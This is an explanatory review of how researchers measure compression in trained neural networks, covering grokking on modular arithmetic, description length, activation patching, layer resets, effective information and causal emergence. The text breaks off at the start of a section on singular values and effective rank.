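# Causal, spectral and algorithmic complexity measures for tracking compression in neural networks

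## Memorising, generalising and what compression means inside a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Complexity measures estimate how much information it takes to specify what the trained network does, counted in bits, directions or working parts. Researchers compute them at successive checkpoints (copies of the weights from one step of training) to find out whether a network has stored its examples one by one or has learned the rule behind them. A rule usually takes less information to state than a long list of its consequences, so a network that switches from storing examples to using the rule should become simpler in some measurable sense, but it is difficult to say which.

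### Fitting the examples and learning the rule

Researchers divide their examples into training data, which the network learns from, and test data, which they hold back. The loss is the penalty for wrong answers. In tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A network that gives equal probability to each of 113 possible answers has a loss of 6.82 bits, and one that always gives the correct answer a probability of 1 has a loss of zero. A network overfits when its training loss is low but its test loss stays high or rises, because it has learned accidental features of its training examples along with any general pattern.

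Memorisation means fitting the training examples without learning a rule that works on unseen ones, and generalisation means performing correctly on examples outside the training set. A network can reach a low training loss either way. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, recounts the 2017 experiments in which Zhang and colleagues trained large networks on random labels. The networks fitted these labels perfectly, although the same designs generalised well on real labels. Researchers can therefore check a complexity measure with a random-label control, in which they train the same network on shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise, and observe how the measure behaves.

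Weight decay, a common remedy for overfitting, shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 1, both common in experiments on this subject, the decay multiplies each weight by 0.999 per step, so a weight that receives no gradient from the loss halves in about 700 steps.

### Grokking on modular arithmetic

Most of the experiments use arithmetic modulo a prime number p. Modular addition works like arithmetic on a clock. We add x and y, then subtract p if the sum reaches p. With p = 113, the pair (100, 50) gives 37. The pairs form a p-by-p table, and researchers train the network on a random part of the table and test it on the rest. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, compared filling in the rest of the table to solving a Sudoku. They presented each number as a separate symbol, so their networks had no access to digits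 or to numerical order.

Their best-known run was on division modulo 97, with half of the table used for training. A small transformer (the network design behind current language models) fitted the training pairs almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other pairs barely moved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million. Power and colleagues used the word grokking for generalisation that comes long after a network has fitted its training data. The delay depends heavily on how much of the table is used for training. On a related task, multiplying permutations of five objects, when the training share was around 25–30%, each percentage point removed from it lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With plenty of data the delay mostly disappears. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalise within the training budget, even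 with 95% of the table.

What rule does such a network end up with? Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took one apart. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 with 30% of the table. It overfitted early and generalised after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set). Inside, the network turns each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. It then scores every candidate answer c by a weighted sum of terms of the form

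cos(2πk(x + y − c)/113)

over five values of k, the key frequencies. All five terms peak at the correct c and largely cancel elsewhere. By their measurements this mechanism grew between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while training and test loss both stayed flat. Test loss fell only afterwards, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar sequence, with memorisation followed by two stages in which weight decay prunes residual noise.

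Researchers still dispute whether grokking needs weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or another regulariser (a device that restrains a network's complexity), and DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) found the same on four modular operations in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*. Yet Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run, although in their other experiments it more than halved the data needed, compared with most alternatives. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a model in which the delay can persist without weight decay, while regularisation determines whether the network can reach a given test target.

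Researchers agree more that the amount of decay matters. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) derived a delay proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ) for weak decay, where η is the learning rate, λ the decay strength and β the optimiser's momentum, and also found the predicted scaling in modular addition. Halving the decay should therefore roughly double the delay. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) ranks weight decay as the dominant factor and finds that it works only within a narrow range. According to the summary in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), a network with too little decay fits its training pairs but fails on the rest, while too much decay prevents the useful representation from forming.

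On this evidence, weight decay is probably not strictly necessary for generalisation, but it often determines how long generalisation takes and whether it happens within the training budget. It also complicates the measurement of compression, because it shrinks the weights whether or not the network has learned a rule. A measure that tracks the size of the weights may therefore fall because of weight decay alone. A control network trained on random labels with the same weight decay helps to separate this effect from the effect of learning a rule.

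### Counting the bits

Kolmogorov complexity gives "amount of information" an exact meaning for a single object. For a string s it is the length of the shortest program that prints s:

K(s) = min { length(q) : program q prints s }

DeMoss and colleagues illustrate Kolmogorov complexity K(s), the length of the shortest program that outputs a string s, with two strings of length N. A string of N ones needs only a short instruction and the number N, which together take about log N bits. A random string has no pattern to exploit, so its shortest program has to contain the string itself and is about N bits long. Changing the programming language changes K(s) by at most a constant that does not depend on s.

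No procedure can compute K in general, because it would have to determine whether each shorter program ever halts. The length of any program that prints s is an upper bound on K, and so is the combined length of a compressed file and its decompressor. Such a bound can be far above K, so a high value may mean that the object is complicated or only that the compressor is weak.

Description length adds the data to the account. For a model M and data D it is

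L = C(M) + H(D | M)

where C(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model and H(D | M) the number needed to state the data once the model is known. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, pictured this as a message. The sender knows the inputs and the correct answers, while the receiver knows only the inputs. The sender transmits the network's weights, followed by the corrections that turn the network's outputs into the right answers. An extra bit of model is worth sending only if it saves more than one bit of corrections.

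For addition modulo 113, the full table has 113² = 12,769 pairs. With the 20% training split that DeMoss and colleagues used, 2,554 of them go into the training set. Each of the 113 answers occurs equally often in the full table, so without a model an answer takes log₂ 113 = 6.82 bits, and the training answers take about 17,400 bits together. A lookup table removes the need for corrections but itself takes about 17,400 bits to send, so it saves nothing. The line of code "return (x + y) % 113" expresses the rule in 20 characters, or 160 bits at eight bits each, and also answers the 10,215 pairs outside the training set.

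| Model | Model bits | Bits for the training answers | Correct on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even guess over 113 answers | about 0 | 17,400 | 0.9% |
| Lookup table | 17,400 | 0 | 0.9%, by guessing |
| Lookup table that ignores the order of x and y | about 15,700 | 0 | about 20% |
| The rule | about 160 | 0 | 100% |

The lookup table that ignores order falls between the extremes. About 500 training pairs, a fifth of the total, have their mirror image in the training set, so about 250 answers are redundant. Dropping the duplicates shortens the table by nearly a tenth, and ignoring order also gives the answers to about a fifth of the unseen pairs. In this example, partial compression brings partial generalisation. More generally, statistical learning theory provides bounds in which the allowance for error on new examples grows with the number of bits in the model. If the researcher shuffles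 the training answers, both reductions in length disappear, and the best description is again close to 17,400 bits long.

### Weights, activations and function

A one-layer transformer of the size used in these experiments has roughly 225,000 weights. At 32 bits each, they take up about 7.2 million bits, over 400 times the length of the lookup table. The weight file is the same size before training, after memorisation and after generalisation. DeMoss and colleagues note that much of its content is noise left over from the random starting values and from training. Compression must therefore mean that something other than the raw file has become shorter, and there are at least three candidates.

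The list of stored weights is the easiest object to measure, since the researcher already has it, but many different lists produce the same outputs. Suppose a neuron is a ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), where z is its weighted input. Doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights changes the stored numbers but not the network's outputs, and such a change is called a reparameterisation. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a reason why the curvature of the loss around a solution explains generalisation only to a limited extent, since reparameterisation can change the curvature without changing the learned function.

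Activations, the values neurons take for a particular input, depend on both the data and the weights. A layer's activations can contain much detail about the input that later layers ignore, so a network with detailed activations can still compute a simple function.

Generalisation depends on the function a network computes, which is its map from inputs to outputs. Two networks that give the same output for every input generalise equally well, even if they work differently inside. But the shortest description of that function is not stored anywhere in the network. A measure of the function must also use inputs outside the training set, because a memorising network and a rule-following one give the same answers on the training pairs.

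Causal measures record how a network's output changes when a researcher alters part of it. When Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies from their network, performance dropped to chance, and when they removed the other 95%, it improved slightly. Spectral measures describe how widely a matrix spreads its strength over directions or frequencies. Effective rank, for example, is roughly the number of directions in use. In Nanda and colleagues' network, ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each key frequency) approximated the 113-by-512 matrix that produces the answer scores, with an error below 0.55% of its norm. Algorithmic measures estimate the length of a description of the weights. DeMoss and colleagues compress the weights after discarding detail that hardly affects the loss, while Bakhtiarifard and colleagues cut the weights into small binary blocks and add up complexity values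 from a table compiled by running small Turing machines.

Spectral and algorithmic measures can disagree. An identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, has the highest possible effective rank because it weights every direction equally, yet a few words describe it completely. The outer product of two random vectors has an effective rank of one, but its description has to include every entry of both vectors.

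### Earlier versions of the idea, 1993 to 2019

The idea that simple weights generalise better predates the work on grokking by three decades. Hinton and van Camp argued that a network avoids overfitting when its weights contain much less information than the answers in the training set, and showed that ordinary weight decay is a rough way to limit that information. If a sender and receiver agree to code each weight w using a normal distribution with mean zero and fixed standard deviation σ, the length of the message needed to send w is a constant plus w²/(2σ²). Minimising the total message length then means minimising the squared errors plus the weight-decay penalty, which is a multiple of the sum of squared weights.

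Hinton and van Camp called this scheme crude because it penalises the size of each weight and assumes that every weight needs the same precision. A network takes fewer bits to describe if some weights can be sent imprecisely, so they added noise to the weights during training and let the noise level adapt. DeMoss and colleagues point out that weight decay limits how much information the weights can hold but does not guarantee simplicity, since small weights can still store fine detail.

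Later work looked for compression in the activations rather than the weights. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked the mutual information between each layer and the input, which is the number of bits the layer's activations reveal about the input. They reported that it rises during a fitting phase and then falls during a longer compression phase. Using information-bottleneck theory, they argued that the compression phase is why deep networks generalise well, and that it is caused by the random, diffusion-like motion of the weights during training on small batches of examples.

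In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updated from a 2018 paper), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues disputed that these claims hold in general. In a network without internal noise, continuous activations determine the input so finely that the mutual information between the two is typically infinite. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had sorted the activations into 30 bins between −1 and 1 to get a finite number. Saxe and colleagues reproduced the compression phase with Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's code, but it disappeared when they replaced the tanh neurons, whose output flattens out at both ends, with ReLU neurons.

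A model with a single hidden neuron shows why. As its incoming weight grows, a tanh neuron spreads its outputs over more bins, and the measured information rises. Once the weight is very large, nearly every output lands in one of the two end bins, which leaves about one bit. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so its measured information keeps rising. The fall therefore comes from large weights and the binning, which is not part of the network's computation. Saxe and colleagues also constructed linear networks that compute the same function, and therefore generalise identically, but differ in mutual information. Some of their networks generalised without compressing, and others compressed without generalising. Training on all the examples at once produced the same compression as training on small batches.

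Their criticism does not rule out a narrower kind of compression. When part of the input was irrelevant to the answer, the hidden layers lost information about that part, even though their total information about the input could keep rising. They lost it while the network was fitting the data, with no separate compression phase afterwards.

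## Causal measures: what changes when a part is altered

Recorded activations can show that a layer holds some piece of information, but not whether later layers use it. Causal measures test this by altering parts of the network and measuring how the output changes. By these measures, a network compresses when its output comes to depend on fewer parts. A related measure, effective information, applies to a whole layer. The researcher feeds the layer random values and measures, in bits, how much information the layer's output carries about them.

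### Activation patching

A transformer reads a short sequence of symbols, such as "50 + 60 =", and keeps a vector of numbers for each position. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each position separately. Every head and block adds its output to the vector at each position. If a researcher deletes one, the vector passes to the next layer without that addition. At the last position, the network converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for each possible answer and outputs the answer with the highest logit.

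Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another run and measures the change in output. For a single attention head and addition modulo 97, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on 50 + 60, for which the correct answer is 13, and record the logits.
2. Run it on 20 + 5, for which the correct answer is 25, and store the head's output at the last position.
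3. Run it on 50 + 60 again, but overwrite the head's output with the stored value and let all later layers recompute.
4. Compare the logits of 13 and 25 with those from the first run.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, turn this comparison into a causal mediation score. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two problems, y₁ and y₂ their correct answers, and ℓ the logit:

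CMS(head) = [ℓ(y₂ | patched run) − ℓ(y₁ | patched run)] − [ℓ(y₂ | s₁) − ℓ(y₁ | s₁)]

Suppose the network gives 13 a logit of 9 and 25 a logit of 1 in the first run, so the second bracket is −8. If patching changes the logits to 6 and 4, the first bracket is −2 and the score is 6. If the head carried all the information about the problem that the output depends on, patching it would reverse the two logits and the score would be 16. A head with no influence scores zero.

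A part can score zero even when the network needs it, because patching transfers only what differs between the two problems. A head that detects the plus sign, for example, would have the same output in both runs, so patching it would change nothing. Researchers therefore usually combine patching with ablation, in which they delete the part or replace its output with something uninformative.

### A 48-layer network on arithmetic modulo 97

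Zhang, Shen and colleagues applied the score to a 48-layer transformer, far deeper than the one- and two-layer networks common in this field. It follows the design of GPT-2, an early language model, with eight attention heads per layer and vectors of 512 numbers. They trained it separately on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 97, using half of the pairs for training (4,704 of 9,409 for the first three operations). They compared checkpoints at 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps (the end of training), which they identify with initialisation, memorisation, the emergence of the rule and full generalisation.

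At 1,000 steps, heads with high scores were spread across all 48 layers. By 10,000 steps, many heads in the middle layers had lost influence. At 100,000 steps, the high scores were concentrated in layers 0–15 and 32–47, with almost nothing in between. In an ablation, bypassing the attention heads of an early or late layer made accuracy collapse, while bypassing those in layers 16–31 had almost no effect. Zhang, Shen and colleagues interpret this as the network memorising with its full capacity and then shedding the parts it no longer needs. On the same checkpoints, they also report that the embedding weights concentrate on a few Fourier frequencies and that a block-based complexity estimate drops, and they build a simplified surrogate model of the transition.

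In the appendix, the causal scores of the five strongest heads had a standard deviation below 0.05 across five random seeds. On 1,000 randomly chosen problems, restoring the identified heads raised the correct answer's logit, while the effects of random controls centred on zero. These checks support the claim that the trained network relies on a limited set of heads. They are weaker evidence that every run arrives at the same arrangement, because the paper allows for "architectural equivalents" of a head in another seed, and the scores could be stable even if the heads' locations differed.

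A more serious gap makes the 1,000-step picture hard to interpret. Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained a network on random labels but report only its block complexity, not its causal scores, so we can't tell whether a network that memorises for 100,000 steps also ends up with silent middle layers. It might, because the 4,704 training answers take only about 31,000 bits to store (6.6 bits each). That is very little for a network of this size, so memorising them should not need all 48 layers.

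The other reason is weight decay. With the paper's learning-rate schedule and a decay strength of 1, a weight that receives no gradient keeps about 61% of its initial size at step 1,000 and less than 0.01% at step 10,000. A layer that the task never needed would therefore still add its random initial output to the vector at step 1,000, but practically nothing at step 10,000. The middle layers could stop contributing on this schedule whether or not the network had found a rule. The researchers trained with decay strengths of both 0 and 1, but they compared the two only on Fourier concentration and the onset of grokking. Causal maps of the random-label network and the network without decay would separate these explanations.

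The paper is also inconsistent about what it measured. The main text places the idle layers at 16–31, but the appendix places them at roughly 4–44. One part of the appendix refers to a 12-layer model instead of a 48-layer one. The text mentions more than 1.5 billion parameters, but 48 layers of the stated width contain about 150 million. The test of which position matters uses five positions, although the stated context length is four. The appendix reports that the layers with the largest fall in block complexity have the highest causal scores (R² of about 0.88), but another passage places the largest fall in the middle of the network, where the scores are lowest.

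This doesn't overturn the broad finding that a deep network can solve modular arithmetic while many of its attention layers contribute little. But the intervention covers only attention heads, while the feed-forward blocks hold about two thirds of each layer's weights. Four checkpoints are also too few to show whether the middle heads lost influence before or after test accuracy rose, because both changes happened between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

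### Resetting whole layers

Instead of altering activations, a researcher can replace the weights of a layer. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, introduced two such tests. Re-initialisation returns one layer of a trained network to the exact random weights it had before training. Re-randomisation gives it new random weights from the same distribution. In both tests the other layers keep their trained weights, and the researcher measures test error without any further training. A layer is robust if the reset barely affects the error, and critical if the reset ruins performance. (The 2019 text uses "ambient" for robust; the 2022 journal version has the term that later work adopted.)

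The first network tested had three hidden layers, each 256 neurons wide, and was trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. Re-initialising the first layer destroyed the network's performance, but re-initialising any later layer did little harm. Re-randomising any layer reduced accuracy to chance.

The upper layers' initial weights were set before training, so they hold no information about the training data, yet the network still works when these layers are reset to them. The description length of such a layer is only the few bits of the random seed that generated it. However, the rest of the network has adapted to those particular random numbers, so another draw from the same distribution will not work. A collapse after re-randomisation therefore does not prove that the layer had stored anything learned from the examples.

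The distance a layer's weights moved during training did not predict whether the layer was critical. Capacity and task difficulty mattered more. The upper layers became more robust as the researchers widened the network, and were less robust on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs that is harder to classify than digits. Zhang, Bengio and Singer conclude that large networks trained on easy tasks use only a few critical layers. They add that if a fraction ρ of m weights tolerates re-initialisation, one can replace m with (1 − ρ)m in a bound on test error that depends on the number of weights, provided one adds the small extra error from the reset. They concede that such bounds are usually too loose to be meaningful for deep networks, and the replacement requires knowing in advance which layers will be robust.

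In residual networks (ResNets), where each block adds its output to a running total as in a transformer, critical blocks occur throughout the network, typically at the start of each stage. Most other blocks could even be re-randomised without much harm, probably because the running total is much larger than what a single block adds to it. Weight decay cannot explain why these blocks were dispensable, because the researchers trained most of the networks without it. The pattern persisted when they added it.

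Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, repeated the tests on 100 MNIST networks with five hidden layers of 512 neurons and an average test accuracy of 96.8%. Many of the networks kept their accuracy after re-initialisation, particularly of the third to fifth layers, but lost it after re-randomisation. The researchers also re-randomised layers of GPT-2 and ran both tests on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They mainly studied measures computed from the weights alone, which failed to distinguish robust layers from critical ones.

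### Why removable parts may still be in use

A part that a network tolerates losing may still be in use, with another part as its backup. Subtracting the parts that pass a removal test from the total can therefore give a badly wrong count of the parts the network uses, and a fall in that count may not be compression.

Suppose two heads each add 5 to the logit of the correct answer, which is otherwise 0, and the highest logit of any wrong answer is 3. With both heads, the correct answer has a logit of 10. If a researcher removes either head, the logit falls to 5 and the network still answers correctly. If the researcher removes both, it answers wrongly. A researcher who removed one head at a time and measured only accuracy would conclude that both were idle, although the network uses both and needs at least one. Measuring the change in logits would reveal the dependence here. It would still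 miss a backup head that is inactive in the intact network and responds only when the other head fails, because removing that backup alone changes nothing.

Joint resets show that this happens in practice. Zhang, Bengio and Singer tested an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 256 neurons, in which each layer above the first was robust to being reset alone. When they re-initialised all of these upper layers together, the network failed. When they reset every other layer instead, they could return about half of the layers to their initial values at once without this failure. In the deeper ResNets, individually robust blocks were also mostly not robust as a group, and resetting alternate blocks helped. Neighbouring layers can apparently compensate for each other to some extent, provided enough trained layers remain between the reset ones.

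The researchers then tested whether a network needs these blocks at all by training ResNets in which all blocks except the first of each stage were either frozen at their random initial values or left out from the start. The table gives test error in per cent.

| Network and data | Full network | One block re-initialised (average) | Blocks frozen during training | Blocks absent during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
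| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

For ResNet152 on CIFAR-10, leaving out dozens of blocks before training lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, but a network trained with those blocks performs much worse if it loses them all at once. So a trained network can depend on parts that the task does not require. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the same omission lowers accuracy by almost ten points, although resetting a single block lowers it by only 0.7 on average. A causal measure describes the solution a network found, not the smallest network that could solve the task, which is closer to what Kolmogorov complexity measures.

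The same caution applies to the 48-layer transformer, whose sixteen middle layers may be idle, or some may compensate when others are removed. Testing every combination of the sixteen would take 65,536 ablations, which is laborious but possible for a small task. For the network's 384 attention heads, testing all pairs alone would take 73,536 ablations, and testing every combination is infeasible. Researchers therefore have to choose which groups to remove, and the number of parts they count as necessary depends on that choice.

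Removal tests can also overstate a part's importance. A reset layer may send the next layer values that never occur in normal operation, and the output may get worse for that reason alone. Patching reduces this risk because the substituted value comes from a real run on a similar problem.

### Effective information

Patching and resets test parts one at a time or in chosen groups. Effective information (EI) summarizes a layer's response to all possible interventions in one number. *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) defines it for two parts of a brain-like system, A and B, as the mutual information between them when A's outputs are replaced with independent random noise. Because the noise comes from outside, any information they share must come from A's effect on B.

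Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, adapted the definition to neural networks. For a layer L₁ that feeds a layer L₂,

EI = I(L₁; L₂) when every neuron in L₁ takes independent, uniformly random values

The definition uses a uniform distribution over input states because that distribution has the highest possible entropy. If the layer is deterministic and has a finite set of states, the input fully determines the output, so the effective information equals the entropy of the output.

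Suppose a layer receives two fair input bits, with all four combinations equally likely. If the layer copies both bits, it has four equally likely outputs, so its effective information is 2 bits. XOR, which outputs 1 if the bits differ, produces 0 and 1 equally often and has 1 bit. AND outputs 1 in one case out of four, which gives ¼ × log₂ 4 + ¾ × log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.81 bits. A layer with a constant output has 0 bits.

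Marrow, Michaud and Hoel split effective information into sensitivity and degeneracy. Sensitivity is the information each connection would transmit if it were the only one, summed over all connections. Degeneracy is sensitivity minus effective information, so it measures how much information is lost because the connections overlap. If a neuron adds two fair bits, each connection alone would transmit 1 bit, so the sensitivity is 2 bits. The sum is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so its entropy, which here equals the effective information, is 1.5 bits. The degeneracy is therefore 0.5 bits, lost because either bit could have produced a sum of 1.

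The "causal plane" plots these two components against each other. Each layer is a point that traces a path during training. Effective information rises when the point moves towards higher sensitivity and falls when it moves towards higher degeneracy. Effective information is zero on the diagonal and stays constant along any path parallel to it.

The preprint of the same paper adds a measure of joint effects. With all inputs random at once, this measure equals the effective information minus the sum of the mutual information between each individual input and each individual output.

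| Rule for two fair bits | Effective information | Sum over single pairs | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy both bits | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| XOR | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Constant output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the first bit twice | 1 | 2 | −1 |

With XOR, neither input alone gives any information about the output, so the whole bit is a joint effect. Copying one bit twice gives a negative value because the sum double-counts the information.

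Effective information does not directly distinguish memorising from generalising, as addition modulo 113 shows. If all input pairs are equally likely, the rule has an effective information of 6.82 bits, and a full table of random answers has about 6.81. The measure gives the number of bits that pass from input to output, regardless of how long a description the mapping needs. If it can separate a rule from a table at all, the difference must lie in how the network's individual layers transmit those bits.

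### Effective information during training

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel tracked the measure in very small networks. The first networks classified irises into three species from four flower measurements and had layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 neurons. The second classified the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from MNIST images reduced to 5 by 5 pixels and had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 neurons. The main experiments used sigmoid neurons, whose output levels off at 0 and 1, with three runs per task. The iris networks trained for 4,000 epochs and the digit networks for 500.

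Effective information changed most when the loss fell fastest. In many runs the hidden and output layers first gained sensitivity, which raised the effective information, and later gained degeneracy, which lowered it again. This order makes sense for a classifier, which must first respond to its input and then merge many inputs into a few classes. The layers of the digit networks moved to clearly different regions of the causal plane, while those of the iris networks differed less and stayed near the diagonal. The preprint also reports larger joint effects in the digit networks. Versions with tanh and ReLU neurons changed in broadly similar ways.

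The researchers then tested two modified versions of the digit network, one with one fewer hidden layer and one with several superfluous layers. Both matched the original's accuracy. The superfluous layers hardly moved in the causal plane and stayed near the diagonal, where effective information is zero. This resembles the result for the middle layers of the 48-layer transformer. But a plain stack of layers, unlike a transformer, has no running total to carry the signal around a layer, so if a layer's effective information were actually zero, nothing could reach the output. The superfluous layers must therefore have transmitted at least the information needed to tell the classes apart.

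Marrow and colleagues suggest that differences between layers may help a network generalise, but their evidence is thin because the two types of network differ in width and number of inputs as well as in task, and the paper has no random-label control. The result most relevant to memorisation is that effective information stayed generally flat in all layers while the networks were overfitting, with training and test performance drifting apart. They take this to mean that the causal structure had settled once the network fitted its task. It also means that the measure did not detect the shift from learning the pattern to fitting chance features of the training set.

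### Bins, wide layers and inputs that never occur

The result depends on how the researcher sorts the neurons' continuous outputs into bins, as in the work on activations that Saxe and colleagues criticised. For a neuron that copies a uniformly random input, the measure gives 3 bits with 8 bins and 6 bits with 64, and it keeps growing as the bins get finer. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel maintain that the value for a layer converges with enough bins and samples. The supplement to the preprint supports this for the sum over single pairs in a layer of 30 neurons, where the other 29 inputs act as noise and blur the fine detail. The copying neuron shows that the claim cannot hold for effective information in general, so values are comparable only if the researcher keeps the bins fixed.

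With fixed bins, effective information also depends on the size of the weights. For a single connection, it peaks at a weight of e (about 2.72) for a sigmoid neuron, coth(1) (about 1.31) for tanh and 1 for ReLU, then declines as the weight grows. Larger weights push sigmoid and tanh neurons into the flat ends of their range. ReLU has no upper limit, so its decline presumably comes from the limited range of the bins. Weight decay can therefore raise or lower effective information without changing what the network has learned, depending on which side of the peak a weight lies. Reparameterisation can do the same, because rescaling the weights into and out of a ReLU neuron can move a connection away from its peak.

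The amount of computation needed rises steeply with layer width. Six neurons with 8 bins each have 8⁶, or 262,144, joint states, and the 10 million random samples used in the preprint can cover each one many times. Thirty neurons have about 10²⁷ states, and the 512-number vectors of the 48-layer transformer have about 10⁴⁶². In the preprint's tests on layers of up to six neurons, the estimate first rose with the number of samples, then fell and levelled off by 10 million. Even the digit network's first layer has 25 inputs, and so about 4 × 10²² input states at 8 bins each. Almost every sample is then a state that has not come up before, so the estimate cannot show whether the same binned input leads to different outputs. The values for that layer are probably too high.

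The sum over single pairs takes less computation. For large layers, the researchers calculated it at sample sizes between 100,000 and 2 million, fitted a curve of the form A/s^α + C, where s is the number of samples, and took the curve's value at 10¹⁵ samples. But this sum misses the joint effects that distinguish XOR from a constant. Modular addition resembles XOR because knowing only one of the two numbers reveals nothing about the answer.

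Even when the measure can be calculated, it depends on more than a layer's behaviour on real data, because uniform noise covers every state the layer could be in and real data occupy a small part of that space. Two layers that behave identically on every real image can have different values because they respond differently to meaningless patterns. Marrow and colleagues regard this independence from data as an advantage, since generalisation concerns inputs the network has not seen. Their argument is strongest when unseen inputs can come from anywhere, but in modular arithmetic they are limited. Each number is one of p symbols, and the held-out pairs are new combinations of those same symbols.

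### Causal emergence

Hoel and colleagues had earlier used effective information to compare descriptions of the same system at different levels of detail. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of this work, defines causal emergence as the effective information of a coarse description minus that of the detailed one. A positive difference means the system has stronger causal relationships at the coarser level. This seems like the kind of compression a generalising network should show, with a few summary variables describing what many neurons do.

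Suppose a system has eight states, where each of the first seven moves to any of those seven with equal probability and the eighth always stays where it is. If a researcher sets the state uniformly at random, the mutual information between that state and the next, called the effective information, is 0.54 bits. Grouping the first seven states into one leaves two states that each lead to themselves, which raises the effective information to 1 bit. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives values of 0.55 and 1 bit for an eight-state system grouped this way, a gain of 0.45 bits.

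That gain comes entirely from the new weighting of the interventions. The random intervention picks the eighth state one time in eight in the detailed description and one time in two in the coarse description. With the original odds, the coarse description would also have 0.54 bits, because grouping the other seven states loses no causally relevant information. Whether the gain is a discovery about the system or a consequence of the definition is open to dispute.

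Yang and colleagues used effective information as a training objective. Their model learns a coarse description of a changing system, predicts the next coarse state and translates it back into the detailed one. In a simulation of an epidemic, they trained the model on data with part of the range removed and tested it on the full range, where it predicted better than the alternatives. Other models with the same reweighting technique did worse, so Yang and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the model's invertible design. Effective information also rose in a version trained without this objective, because that version learned to predict. This is evidence that higher effective information can accompany better generalisation in models of dynamics, but the researchers maximised it deliberately, and their results do not show that ordinary training compresses a classifier.

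Few applications from 2025 and 2026 to networks during training have come to light. The closest is *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), which follows a different measure, Ψ, at each epoch. Let V be a learned summary of the network's state and Yⁱ the state of neuron i. Then

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Yⁱ now; V next)

A positive Ψ means that the summary predicts its own future better than the individual neurons do when their separate predictions are added up. If many neurons carry the same information, the sum counts it many times, so Ψ can be negative in large networks even where emergence exists. The paper therefore compares values relative to the first epoch. Although Ψ is called a measure of causal emergence, it is calculated from the states that occur as the network runs, without any intervention, so a common cause could produce the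 same correlations.

Other recent work estimates causal emergence from singular values, without searching for the best grouping. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches its input along each of a set of perpendicular directions. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) takes the singular values of the matrix of transition probabilities between a system's states and estimates emergence as σ₂ − γ*, the second-largest singular value minus the average of the remaining ones. In the eight-state example, the singular values are 1, 1 and six zeros, so the estimate is 1. If each of the eight states led only to itself, all eight values would be 1 and the estimate would be 0, since no grouping could improve on the detailed description. *SVD-based Causal Emergence for Gaussian Iterative Systems* (2025) extends the approach to continuous systems with Gaussian noise and finds that the covariance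 matrix also contains crucial information.

Both methods start from a rule that takes a system from one state to the next within the same set of states. A layer that turns 25 numbers into 6 is not such a rule, and the singular values of its weight matrix do not mean the same thing as those of a transition matrix. The methods could work on a recurrent network, which updates the same neurons repeatedly, but using them on the feed-forward networks and transformers in most grokking experiments would first require a new definition of the state.

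## Effective rank and Fourier concentration

Spectral measures count the directions or frequencies that carry most of the strength of a network's weights or activations, rather than counting its working parts. By these measures, a network compresses when that count falls. Most of them need only a saved checkpoint or the activations from an ordinary run, not the interventions that patching and ablation require, so researchers can track them through training with little compute.

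### Singular values and effective rank

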